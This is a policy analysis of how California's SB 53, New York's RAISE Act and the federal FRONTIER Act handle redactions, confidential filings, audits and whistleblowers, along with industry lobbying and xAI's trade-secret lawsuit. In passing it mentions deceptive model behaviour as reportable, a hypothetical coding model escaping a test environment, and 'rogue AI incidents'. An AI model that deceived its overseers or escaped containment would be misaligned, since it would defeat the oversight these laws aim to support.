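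The complaint about the schedule is weak, because the act lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. The concern about theft is more serious. A single state office will hold information about the most worrying internal models of every large developer, which makes it an obvious target. The act requires the Office to take "all necessary precautions" against unauthorised access, but this doesn't guarantee that an emergency-management agency can keep out a foreign intelligence service. But since the developer writes the summary, it can describe a risk without including the technical details a thief would want.

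To support their objection, the groups claimed that Newsom's expert working group "warns against this level of disclosure". They quoted the same two sentences the coalition had used in July, which are about disclosing vulnerabilities to the public, not giving confidential summaries to a government office. If anything, those sentences support confidential channels, because they advise first warning those who can fix a problem.

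Legislators had moved the most sensitive documents out of public view and into private submissions to the government, but the trade groups' letter shows that they objected to this as well. Their objection undermines the argument, often made by companies that oppose publication, that they would rather inform the government privately. The developers' resistance to the EU's documentation form had undermined the same argument a few months earlier.

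In the rest of the letter, the groups wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, said that existing whistleblower law was sufficient, and complained that the bill ignored small developers of powerful models. The last complaint overlooked the new duties for smaller developers. At the hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce's representative spoke only briefly and referred the committee to the letter, and the other trade groups endorsed those comments. The committee then approved the bill 12 to 1.

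### The case for the signed law

The law's strongest point is that a large developer must now follow the framework it publishes. The 8 July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a framework, and the committee added the words "comply with" later that month. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who called this "fundamentally the basis of this bill". She said companies would define their own protocols, publish them and "then they will have to follow them". The September amendments kept this duty and set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

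Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, made a similar argument at the September hearing. Many companies had already promised to test their models and be open about the results, he said, and SB 53 would be the first legislation "to actually hold them accountable to those promises". Such accountability would be valuable even if the law produced no new information, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

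Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It argued that competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes unless the law set a minimum. Anthropic stood to benefit because it already published a framework and detailed reports on its models, and the law would require rivals to do the same, though this does not make its argument wrong.

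In its endorsement, Anthropic also argued that developers "should be required to provide greater detail" about their tests, evaluations and safeguards, a criticism the trade groups would not have welcomed. It added that sharing such information had strengthened its work. This is evidence against the claim that detailed disclosure necessarily gives away valuable secrets, although Anthropic may have less to lose from it than some of its competitors do.

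The September changes work against each other, because a duty to follow a framework is only as strong as the framework. A company can easily keep a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" before a release. The July text addressed this problem by requiring auditors to report any instance in which the framework was not "stated clearly enough to determine" whether the company had complied with it. Legislators deleted that requirement in the same week that they stopped asking for specific detail.

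### The case against

The most detailed criticism comes from the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newspaper, which compared SB 53's whistleblower provisions with those in other industries. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees and cover a wider range of safety hazards. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, had backed earlier drafts but told the paper they were unhappy with the final protections.

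Another supporter, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, defended the change. He told the paper that protecting too many people might lead to more misuse, and that his group took seriously the developers' wish to protect their trade secrets. Concern for trade secrets does not explain the change very well, because a contractor with the same protection would still not have been free to give secrets to a competitor.

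The paper is right that the protection became much narrower, but it overstates how much. It describes employees as unprotected until harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe or report a violation of the law, but that exception covers most of what the act is about. A catastrophic risk is by definition a "foreseeable and material risk", so an employee in a safety role is protected when reporting one before anyone is hurt, and needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

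The paper also lists trade-secret redactions among the ways the final law was weaker, but the bill had allowed them since 8 July. It reports that legislators cut fines for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, which is true only of repeat offences. The July maximum for a first knowing violation that created a serious danger was already $1 million. For less dangerous violations, the maximum rose. A developer that knowingly redacted too much without endangering anyone would have faced at most $100,000 under the July text, but could face $1 million under the final law. The final law also has no 30-day period for correcting even a first, unknowing mistake. The trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

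Higher fines deter a company only if it expects to be caught. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argues that without audits the bill's enforcement is "more 'trust' than 'verify'", a play on the working group's motto of "trust but verify". On this account, catching a company that broke its own framework would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The article describes the bill before 5 September, when contractors still counted as insiders. They no longer do in the signed law, so the argument applies more strongly to it.

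The audits were the only provision that would have shown an outsider the full documents every year. Their loss can be exaggerated, since they would not have begun until 2030 and the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor. But without them, a company that quietly breaks its framework faces little risk under the act if its safety staff stay silent out of loyalty or fear.

According to Transformer, published frameworks could also be useful without state enforcement. If a model causes harm and the victims sue, the frameworks could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. The victims' lawyers could also seek the unredacted text through the court if they sue before the developer's five-year duty to keep it ends.

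## The RAISE Act, June 2025 to March 2026: New York adopts California's wording

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have let state officials read nearly everything a developer redacted from its published safety framework. The law that replaced it in March 2026 copies California's redaction clause and does not give officials that right, although it requires developers to publish more. The trade groups and investors who fought the bill focused on audits, liability, thresholds and fines, and did not ask for wider confidentiality in their public letters.

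### Earlier versions and the lost audit

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Gounardes's first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dates from 27 March 2025 and closely resembles the final SB 1047. It would have required large developers to publish their frameworks with "appropriate redactions", send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and supply the full text on request. Each redaction had to be "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, national security, trade secrets or information confidential by law.

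Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, starting as soon as the act took effect. The auditor would have read unredacted material, and the developer would have published the auditor's report under the same redaction rules. The framework had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

Legislators amended the bill on 3 June and again on 9 June, and the Senate passed it on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The audit seems to have survived the first amendment, because the Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) still objected to it on 9 June. The second amended version had no audit, no whistleblower protections and no requirement that outsiders be able to check whether a developer follows its framework.

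According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores said New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports no similar explanation for the removal of the audits. That removal was easy to miss, and six months later a law firm's note to clients, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), still listed yearly audits and published audit reports among the act's requirements.

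### What the June bill would have disclosed

The bill that passed, which AGORA reproduces, redefined "appropriate redactions". A developer could redact its framework where "necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, or information that state or federal law made confidential or otherwise controlled. It could redact for public safety only to the extent that it could "reasonably predict" the risk. National security was no longer a separate ground, though the provision for legally controlled information would have covered much of the same material.

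The Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would have received the redacted framework automatically. Either could then have asked for a version "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". The wording in the March text had been "unredacted". The new exception would presumably have covered material such as classified information about nuclear weapons, which a developer might hold after testing a model with a federal agency and could not lawfully show to a state official. It did not cover trade secrets, so a company could have withheld them from the public but not from these two offices.

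This access covered only the framework. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but they kept the records themselves, and the bill, like SB 1047, gave officials no express right to see them. The public would have learned how a developer tested its models but not what the tests found, because the bill did not require developers to publish results. Developers also did not have to explain their redactions.

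The bill also lacked a public-records exemption. To withhold an incident report, or a full framework that the Attorney General had obtained, the state would have had to rely on the general exemptions in New York's freedom-of-information law. Developers could reasonably have objected to this, but their trade groups' letters do not mention it.

The June text was stricter than it looks in two ways. It defined "deploy" to include using a model inside the company for purposes other than developing or evaluating models, so a developer would have had to publish a framework before using an unreleased model in that way. It also barred developers from knowingly making materially misleading "omissions" in their documents, so the Attorney General could have challenged a framework that left out something important without indicating that anything was missing.

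### How a chapter amendment works

New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to receive and act on a bill that passed in June. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* explains that once the legislature formally delivers the bill, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. She can also negotiate a chapter amendment during that period.

The governor first sends the sponsors a "redline", a copy of the bill marked with the changes she wants. If she and the legislature's leaders agree on changes, she signs the original bill, and legislators then introduce a second bill that amends it. The original version remains on the statute book until both chambers pass the second bill and she signs it.

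The procedure suits small corrections but is not limited to them. The governor has a strong bargaining position because the sponsors may lose the whole bill if they refuse. The public normally sees the new wording only when legislators introduce the second bill, after the bargaining has ended.

### Hochul's proposal and the December deal

Governor Kathy Hochul sent her redline on 9 December 2025. Two people who had read it told the journalist Issie Lapowsky (2025), writing in *Transformer*, that it replaced the entire RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, minimally changed. One of them described the message to legislators as "Take it or leave it." MultiState says that Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if they refused.

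City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an apparent stalemate followed by a compromise. Legislators kept the California text as the base and won several changes to it:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and the period starts once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.
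- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California asks how the developer "approaches" it.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the act and can make rules.

The final law does not restore the June bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also replaces the bill's definition of a large developer, which was based on spending on computing power, with California's revenue threshold. A company that has built a powerful model but earns little therefore does not count as a large developer.

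Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December. Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, so it seems to have been nominally in force for eight days. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

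### The three texts side by side

The table compares the June bill with the amending law (New York State Senate bill S. 8828) and the signed version of SB 53.

| Subject | New York, June 2025 | New York, March 2026 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy of staff and customers, legal confidentiality or control | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Same as New York, March 2026 |
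| Explanation of redactions | None | "Character and justification" of each | Same |
| Keeping the full text | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years | Five years |
| Officials' access to redacted text | On request, except where federal law forbids it | No express right | No express right |
| Test results | Developer keeps them | Published summaries | Published summaries |
| Internal-use risk assessments | No separate filing | Confidential summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
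| Public-records exemption | None | Incident reports and internal-use assessments | Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports |
| Passing filings to other agencies | Not addressed | Allowed for incident reports and internal-use summaries | Allowed for incident and employees' reports, but not internal-use summaries |

The California text requires some public disclosures that the June bill did not. Developers will have to publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of its test results, and explain any redactions. They must also comply with the framework they publish, whereas the June bill required them only to "implement" it. The rewrite weakened the penalties and the ban on dangerous releases, but it did not simply weaken the publication requirements, as most of the press coverage implies.

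State officials lose more. Suppose a developer cites trade secrets to black out the part of its framework describing what it will do when a model passes a danger threshold. Under the June bill, a lawyer in the Attorney General's office could have asked for the passage, read it and judged whether it contained a secret. Under the March law, the lawyer can read the developer's explanation for the redaction, but would have to use general investigative powers to see the passage itself.

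The new rule against misleading statements also leaves out the word "omissions" and includes California's good-faith exception. It no longer requires that the developer acted knowingly, which makes some false statements easier to punish. But the new law relies on summaries, where omissions are the main risk, so the word would have been more useful in this version than in June's.

### How far New York went beyond California

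*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck 2026), a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the difference between "approaches" and "handles" as possibly "non-substantive". That seems right for the verbs. New York's phrase "in detail" is more important, though the chart does not discuss it. A developer that explains in two sentences how it sets danger thresholds might satisfy California, but would have trouble calling that explanation detailed. Companies will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's phrase could also improve what Californians read.

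New York's office also has more freedom to share what it receives. California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing on a report, as Gluck notes, while New York's may choose whether to consider them. The New York office must consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General, who enforces the act. New York's law requires only "reasonable" precautions against unauthorised access to internal-use reports, while California's requires "all necessary" ones.

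Both states let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own. New York requires developers that do this to send copies of their federal reports to the office.

The most important addition may be the office's power to make rules. The office may consider new reporting or publication requirements, and the act gives "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" as an example. The redaction clause applies when a developer "publishes" a document, so the office could argue that a copy sent privately must be complete. That would restore much of the access officials lost in December, and it would not require another vote. Developers could answer that the framework the act describes is the published one, and that the act only lets the office consider such a rule and does not require it to adopt one.

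Under a rule of this kind, the office would hold full frameworks, which the public-records exemption does not mention. The general public-records law would govern their disclosure, so developers would have good reason to ask for an express exemption.

The exemption, which legislators wrote to reassure companies, also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-use assessments filed "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A person requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. A court would probably reject this argument, since the act elsewhere directs the office to let developers submit the summaries "confidentially" and the clause would have no effect under any other reading.

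The March law also narrowed incident reporting, which reduces what officials themselves learn. The June bill covered any theft of model weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The March law, like California's, covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) describes the final law as requiring reports only after harm has occurred, except for predicted catastrophes. That description is nearly right, but as in California, some deceptive behaviour by a model is also reportable even if nobody has been hurt.

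### What trade groups and investors asked for

Most opponents wanted to stop the bill, so their letters contain more objections than proposed amendments. On 12 May, eight organisations and one individual signed a joint letter, which the R Street Institute (2025) published. The signatories included the Business Software Alliance, the Software & Information Industry Association, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. They objected to yearly audits, liability for other people's misuse of a model, fines tied to computing costs, and New York's apparent attempt to regulate developers nationwide.

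On 29 May, about 30 investors, including Ron Conway and Fred Wilson, wrote to legislators asking them to reconsider the audit and liability provisions (Empire Report, *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, 2025). They thought there were too few qualified auditors and that a new auditing industry might end up dictating product development. The Consumer Technology Association said that such auditors did not yet exist and that nobody had settled what standards they should apply.

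The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a member of the May coalition, also sent its own letter on 3 June. CCIA (2025) objected to liability for third parties and to a clause that voided contracts shifting liability to users. It argued that open-source developers could not function without such contracts. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, also focused on liability and called the number of computing operations a poor measure of risk.

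The table follows the main objections through the drafts.

| Objection | March 2025 | June 2025 | March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | Met |
| Fines based on computing costs | Up to 5% of the cost of training, then 15% | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Met |
| Ban on shifting liability to users by contract | Included | Removed | Removed | Met |
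| Responsibility for misuse by others | Harm that the developer made "substantially easier or more likely" | Only foreseeable and preventable harm to which the developer was a substantial contributor | Ban on risky releases removed; broader definition of risk for disclosure | Partly met |
| Reach beyond New York | No express limit | Only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same | Partly met |
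| Threshold based on computing | Number of operations and cost | Number of operations and cost | Number of operations; revenue for the main duties | Partly met |

None of these letters mentions trade secrets or redactions. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page from the American Innovators Network, doesn't mention them either. The group is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the page's only objection to documentation is that it would burden startups. Confidentiality was a small part of the public case against the RAISE Act. It was a larger part in California, where several of the same groups complained later that summer about redactions and "a roadmap for bad actors".

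NetChoice, whose members include large technology companies, came closest to requesting confidentiality. In its letter of 17 June, *Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) argued that making developers describe how they reduce "the risk of critical harm" would compel speech and so raise First Amendment concerns. If a court accepted this, developers would not have to publish a framework and so would have nothing to redact. But the argument is about whether the state can require the disclosure, and it would apply even if the framework contained nothing secret.

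The objections still affected how much information would leave a developer. The groups objected to the cost of audits and the shortage of auditors, but when legislators removed the audit requirement, they also removed the only outsiders with a right to read everything. Axios reports that AI companies and startups later wanted the act to resemble California's SB 53 more closely. That demand had a similar effect, because replacing the June text with California's removed the Attorney General's access to redacted passages. No group is on record as having asked for that access to be removed.

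It is hard to say exactly what industry wanted, because accounts differ on the position of Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city. Tech:NYC (2025) opposed the June bill because of "heavy compliance burdens". Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reports that the group's representative later told the *New York Times* that it wanted a closer match with California's law. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. The accounts do not identify the wording. When Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California's law as a way to reduce "patchwork policy".

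### The campaign and its money

Of the 79 letters to legislators counted by the San Francisco Public Press, 73 supported the bill, including letters from safety groups, startups and independent experts. The count weights every letter equally, though a single letter against the bill could represent several trade associations.

Opponents also spent heavily on advertising. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network spent more than $300,000 during 2025 to oppose AI regulation in New York. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the group spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's decision, when it was also sending New Yorkers text messages. These figures probably overlap.

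Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers gave or pledged a much larger sum, more than $100 million, to the super PAC Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. The money was for elections nationwide, and only part of it went towards New York. The fund opposed Bores, who was running for Congress, and one of its affiliates released its first advertisement against him in the week of Hochul's redline. In it, the affiliate accused him of writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators" and would cost jobs, according to Dayen.

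One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul, but the source was guessing at her motives. The advertisement probably came too late to shape the complete replacement text she sent the same week, though the super PAC had made its opposition to Bores public in November.

Hochul raised money from both sides. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought her campaign nearly $250,000, while Conway and Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, helped her raise money from the technology industry. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations had "no impact on government decisions". Supporters of the bill also campaigned. In December, for example, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published a letter in which parents accused AI companies of "an aggressive lobbying campaign" against basic safety rules.

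### The sponsors' account

On the day Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, presented the outcome as a victory. In their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they promised "nation-leading protections" despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". As the San Francisco Public Press points out, they did not mention in the release that they had agreed to rewrite the law. They were more open about the changes with City & State. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country.

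The claim is defensible for incident deadlines, the detail of frameworks and the powers of the new office. It is harder to defend for whistleblowers, because New York's act does not mention them, while California's protects them.

In January, Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he and Bores had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He called the deal a pragmatic compromise and said Hochul's office had insisted on following California and the sponsors could not persuade her staff otherwise. His communications director, Billy Richling, said the sponsors had originally written the rule on stolen weights to "close a loophole" in California's law, so removing it was a concession. Neither sponsor's published explanation covers the Attorney General's right to see redacted text.

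Gounardes also said he would try to fix the law later. In a bill printed on 15 May, he proposed yearly checks by an outside verifier (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would read the unredacted versions of everything a developer published, then report whether the redactions complied with the act and where the framework needed more detail. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, which responds to the complaint that the profession had no standards.

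The Attorney General and the new office could inspect the full report. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish a summary without trade secrets or dangerous details. The bill exempts the full report from freedom-of-information requests, an exemption missing from the March 2025 audit proposal.

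## 2026: the exemptions in use, in court and in federal proposals

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so developers have worked under its exemptions for almost a year. They have published safety frameworks, but outsiders know little about their redactions and even less about what they have told the state in confidence. In the same year, xAI asked a federal court to block another California disclosure law on trade-secret grounds, and members of Congress proposed a bill that would override much of SB 53. The bill would also give federal officials the unredacted documents that California's officials have no express right to see.

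### SB 53 in its first year

In November 2025, companies were still working out how to protect their trade secrets under the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected compliance to be fairly easy because the companies were "basically already doing these things".

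Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic wrote a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing policy, according to the website TensorFeed.

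This split affects what the state can enforce. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act, so a company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one. A company can also have harmless reasons for keeping two documents. A voluntary policy can address risks that the law doesn't cover, and a company may be more willing to try a new commitment if dropping it later wouldn't break the law.

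It is unclear whether any developer has used the redaction clause. A blacked-out passage in a safety framework would be easy to spot, but no example seems to have attracted much attention. Even if developers have redacted nothing, they may have left a good deal out of their summaries.

### Changes that developers did not announce

A developer can also make information harder to find by changing a framework without saying what it changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often this happens. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the frameworks that twelve developers had published since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

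For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn what had happened to the commitment. Suppose a developer used to promise outside testing of every new model and now promises it only for some of them. There are three possibilities:

- The developer writes that it will now use outside testers less often. Zhu would count this change as announced.
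- The developer writes that it has revised its approach to outside testing. This is a partial announcement, because readers cannot tell whether the promise became stronger or weaker.
- The developer publishes an account that does not mention outside testing. The change is silent.

Developers did not fully announce 64% of material changes, and they did not announce 30% at all. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not fully announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

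These figures have several limitations. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and nobody else coded the documents independently. When the model repeated the work, its results matched closely on which changes were material, but less closely on which ones developers had announced. The study also mostly compares companies' general safety policies, not documents they wrote for SB 53, so the 64% figure doesn't measure how often companies broke the law. Weakening a commitment may also be sensible if the original turned out to be unworkable.

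The study does identify a gap in SB 53. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but does not have to list the changes. Zhu recommends requiring such a list. A trade-secret objection would be hard to justify, since the developer has already published both versions.

The gap is wider if the old version is no longer available. The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts the framework. As Zhu points out, readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot check whether that is accurate. SB 53's five-year retention rule applies only to redacted material, so it does not seem to require the company to keep the earlier versions available.

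Anthropic's practice is much better for its voluntary policy. It has published a marked-up copy showing every textual change since version 2.2. Zhu examined one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all visible in the marked-up copy. The company's written notes fully announced only three of the five. xAI, by contrast, published no account of any of its four revisions.

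### Confidential filings in California

A large developer on SB 53's default schedule should have sent the Office of Emergency Services three summaries of its internal-use assessments by the end of September 2026. The public cannot request them, and the Office does not have to publish even a count. Outsiders therefore cannot find out from the state whether a particular company filed on time or whether its summaries contain anything useful.

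The act also leaves the contents of these summaries largely to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosing a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards around it and who is responsible for decisions about it. The paper considers the risks of disclosure for each category, and its list is intended for both public documents and private reports to regulators. The Office could use a list like this to judge the summaries it receives, although the act gives it no clear power to require developers to follow one.

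The public will get its first official information from the state's annual incident report, which is due from 1 January 2027. The report may be very short, because so few companies build frontier models that officials may have to leave out almost every detail of an incident to avoid identifying the developer. For example, an informed reader might guess the company from a sentence about a coding model that escaped from a test environment.

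The report could still be a useful check on the definition of an incident. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) refers to "a summer of rogue AI incidents" in 2026. If the state counts far fewer incidents than companies and journalists described that year, the most likely explanations are that the legal definition is too narrow or that developers did not report everything they should have.

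Enforcement is also hard to judge from outside. The Attorney General can investigate a developer without announcing it, and a company may correct a problem before the state sues. A lack of lawsuits would therefore not show that developers were complying.

### The EU's stronger powers

By August 2025, the signatories of the EU Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it did not commit to the Model Documentation Form.

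It is hard to tell how much the Code has added to what the public can read. Companies started publishing safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, before the Code existed, so a framework on a company's website is weak evidence that the Code's publication clause is working.

Regulators gained more access to information on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, whether or not a company has signed the Code. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. Neither article makes trade secrecy a ground for refusal, though Article 78 requires officials to keep what they receive confidential.

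These powers make the concessions that developers won on the documentation form less important. The form requires only a short, general account of the training process, but the Commission can now ask for more if it has a reason to. It still has to know what to ask for, and a company cannot easily supply details it never recorded. But the Commission has an express right to ask, which California's officials lack.

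### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. It took effect on the same day as SB 53 but has no clause allowing developers to redact trade secrets.

xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution.

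The trade-secret argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which prevents the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so a law that forces a company to publish one might amount to taking its property. The company must first show that the information is a trade secret, which xAI had trouble doing.

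On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he accepted xAI's right to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found the trade secret claim too abstract. xAI needed to show that the particular information it would have to publish met the legal definition of a trade secret, not just state that training data is valuable.

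This was a ruling on emergency relief, and the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When courts become the regulator* that it did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI could still win with more specific evidence. It has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief there on 22 July arguing for greater transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP expected a decision later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

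CAIDP also objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from others, including personal data and copyrighted works. That is a fair objection for the individual documents, but a company's selection and mix of them can still be secret. It matters more whether a high-level summary would reveal that selection.

xAI's competitors have shown that it need not. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries when Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, discussed the case. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* examines several of these documents. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "We also develop our systems using synthetic data", which tells a competitor almost nothing. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, though it did admit that it might train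 on copyrighted material.

If OpenAI's statement satisfies the law, xAI can comply without giving up any valuable secret, but the public learns very little. If the state requires more detail, the public will learn more, but xAI's trade-secret claim will also be stronger.

SB 53 is less exposed to this kind of challenge because it lets developers redact trade secrets instead of losing them. The redaction clause would help the state much less against xAI's First Amendment claim, which, like NetChoice's argument against the RAISE Act, does not depend on secrecy. If the Ninth Circuit accepted a broad version of that claim, developers might challenge the duty to publish any safety framework.

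### The FRONTIER Act

The state laws also face a threat from Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it.

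NetChoice objected on trade-secret grounds to the draft's provisions on audits and data sharing, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance had made the same kind of objection to SB 53's audits a year earlier. Both groups were objecting to people seeing a developer's information in private, not to its publication.

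In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

The bill borrows much of its structure from SB 53. This fits the pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, in which modest state laws that mirror industry practice survive and may then become a model for Congress. But the sponsors made several changes to who can see which information.

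| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
| Standard for redacting frameworks and transparency reports | "Necessary" | None stated |
| Officials' access to redacted text | No express right | Developer sends an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department |
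| Internal-use assessments | Confidential summary; no duty on officials to review it | Confidential summary; officials must review it |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Always reportable |
| Outside checks | None | Yearly compliance audit; continuous assessment of the largest developers |
| Public-records exemption | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employees' reports | Reports and supporting material from assessments of the largest developers |

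The bill's most important change would require a developer that redacts part of a published document to send the full version to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have received the full version only on request. Since the new bill would make delivery automatic, a developer would know that someone might compare its explanation of a redaction with the redacted text.

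The bill would weaken the public's position in some respects. "Risk-prevention mechanisms" is a broad ground for redaction, because a safety framework largely describes how a company prevents risks. A developer might argue that disclosing almost any detail about a safeguard would make the safeguard easier to defeat. The bill also drops SB 53's requirement that each redaction be "necessary", though the Under Secretary could set standards for developers' justifications by regulation.

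The transparency report must include "information relating to" the results of risk assessments. That might mean the results themselves or only a description of them, and the drafters added to the ambiguity by calling the report's contents "summaries" elsewhere. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report or "convey a false impression". The ban on false impressions is useful because a summary that leaves out the worst results can mislead readers without containing a false sentence. There is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

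A developer could also delay publishing a transparency report if it released a model to customers under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. It would send the report to the Under Secretary at once and publish it when it first released the model without those obligations. This seems reasonable for a short trial with, say, companies that defend computer networks. But the bill sets no time limit, so a powerful model could stay in restricted use for years without a public report.

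### Who would check the redactions

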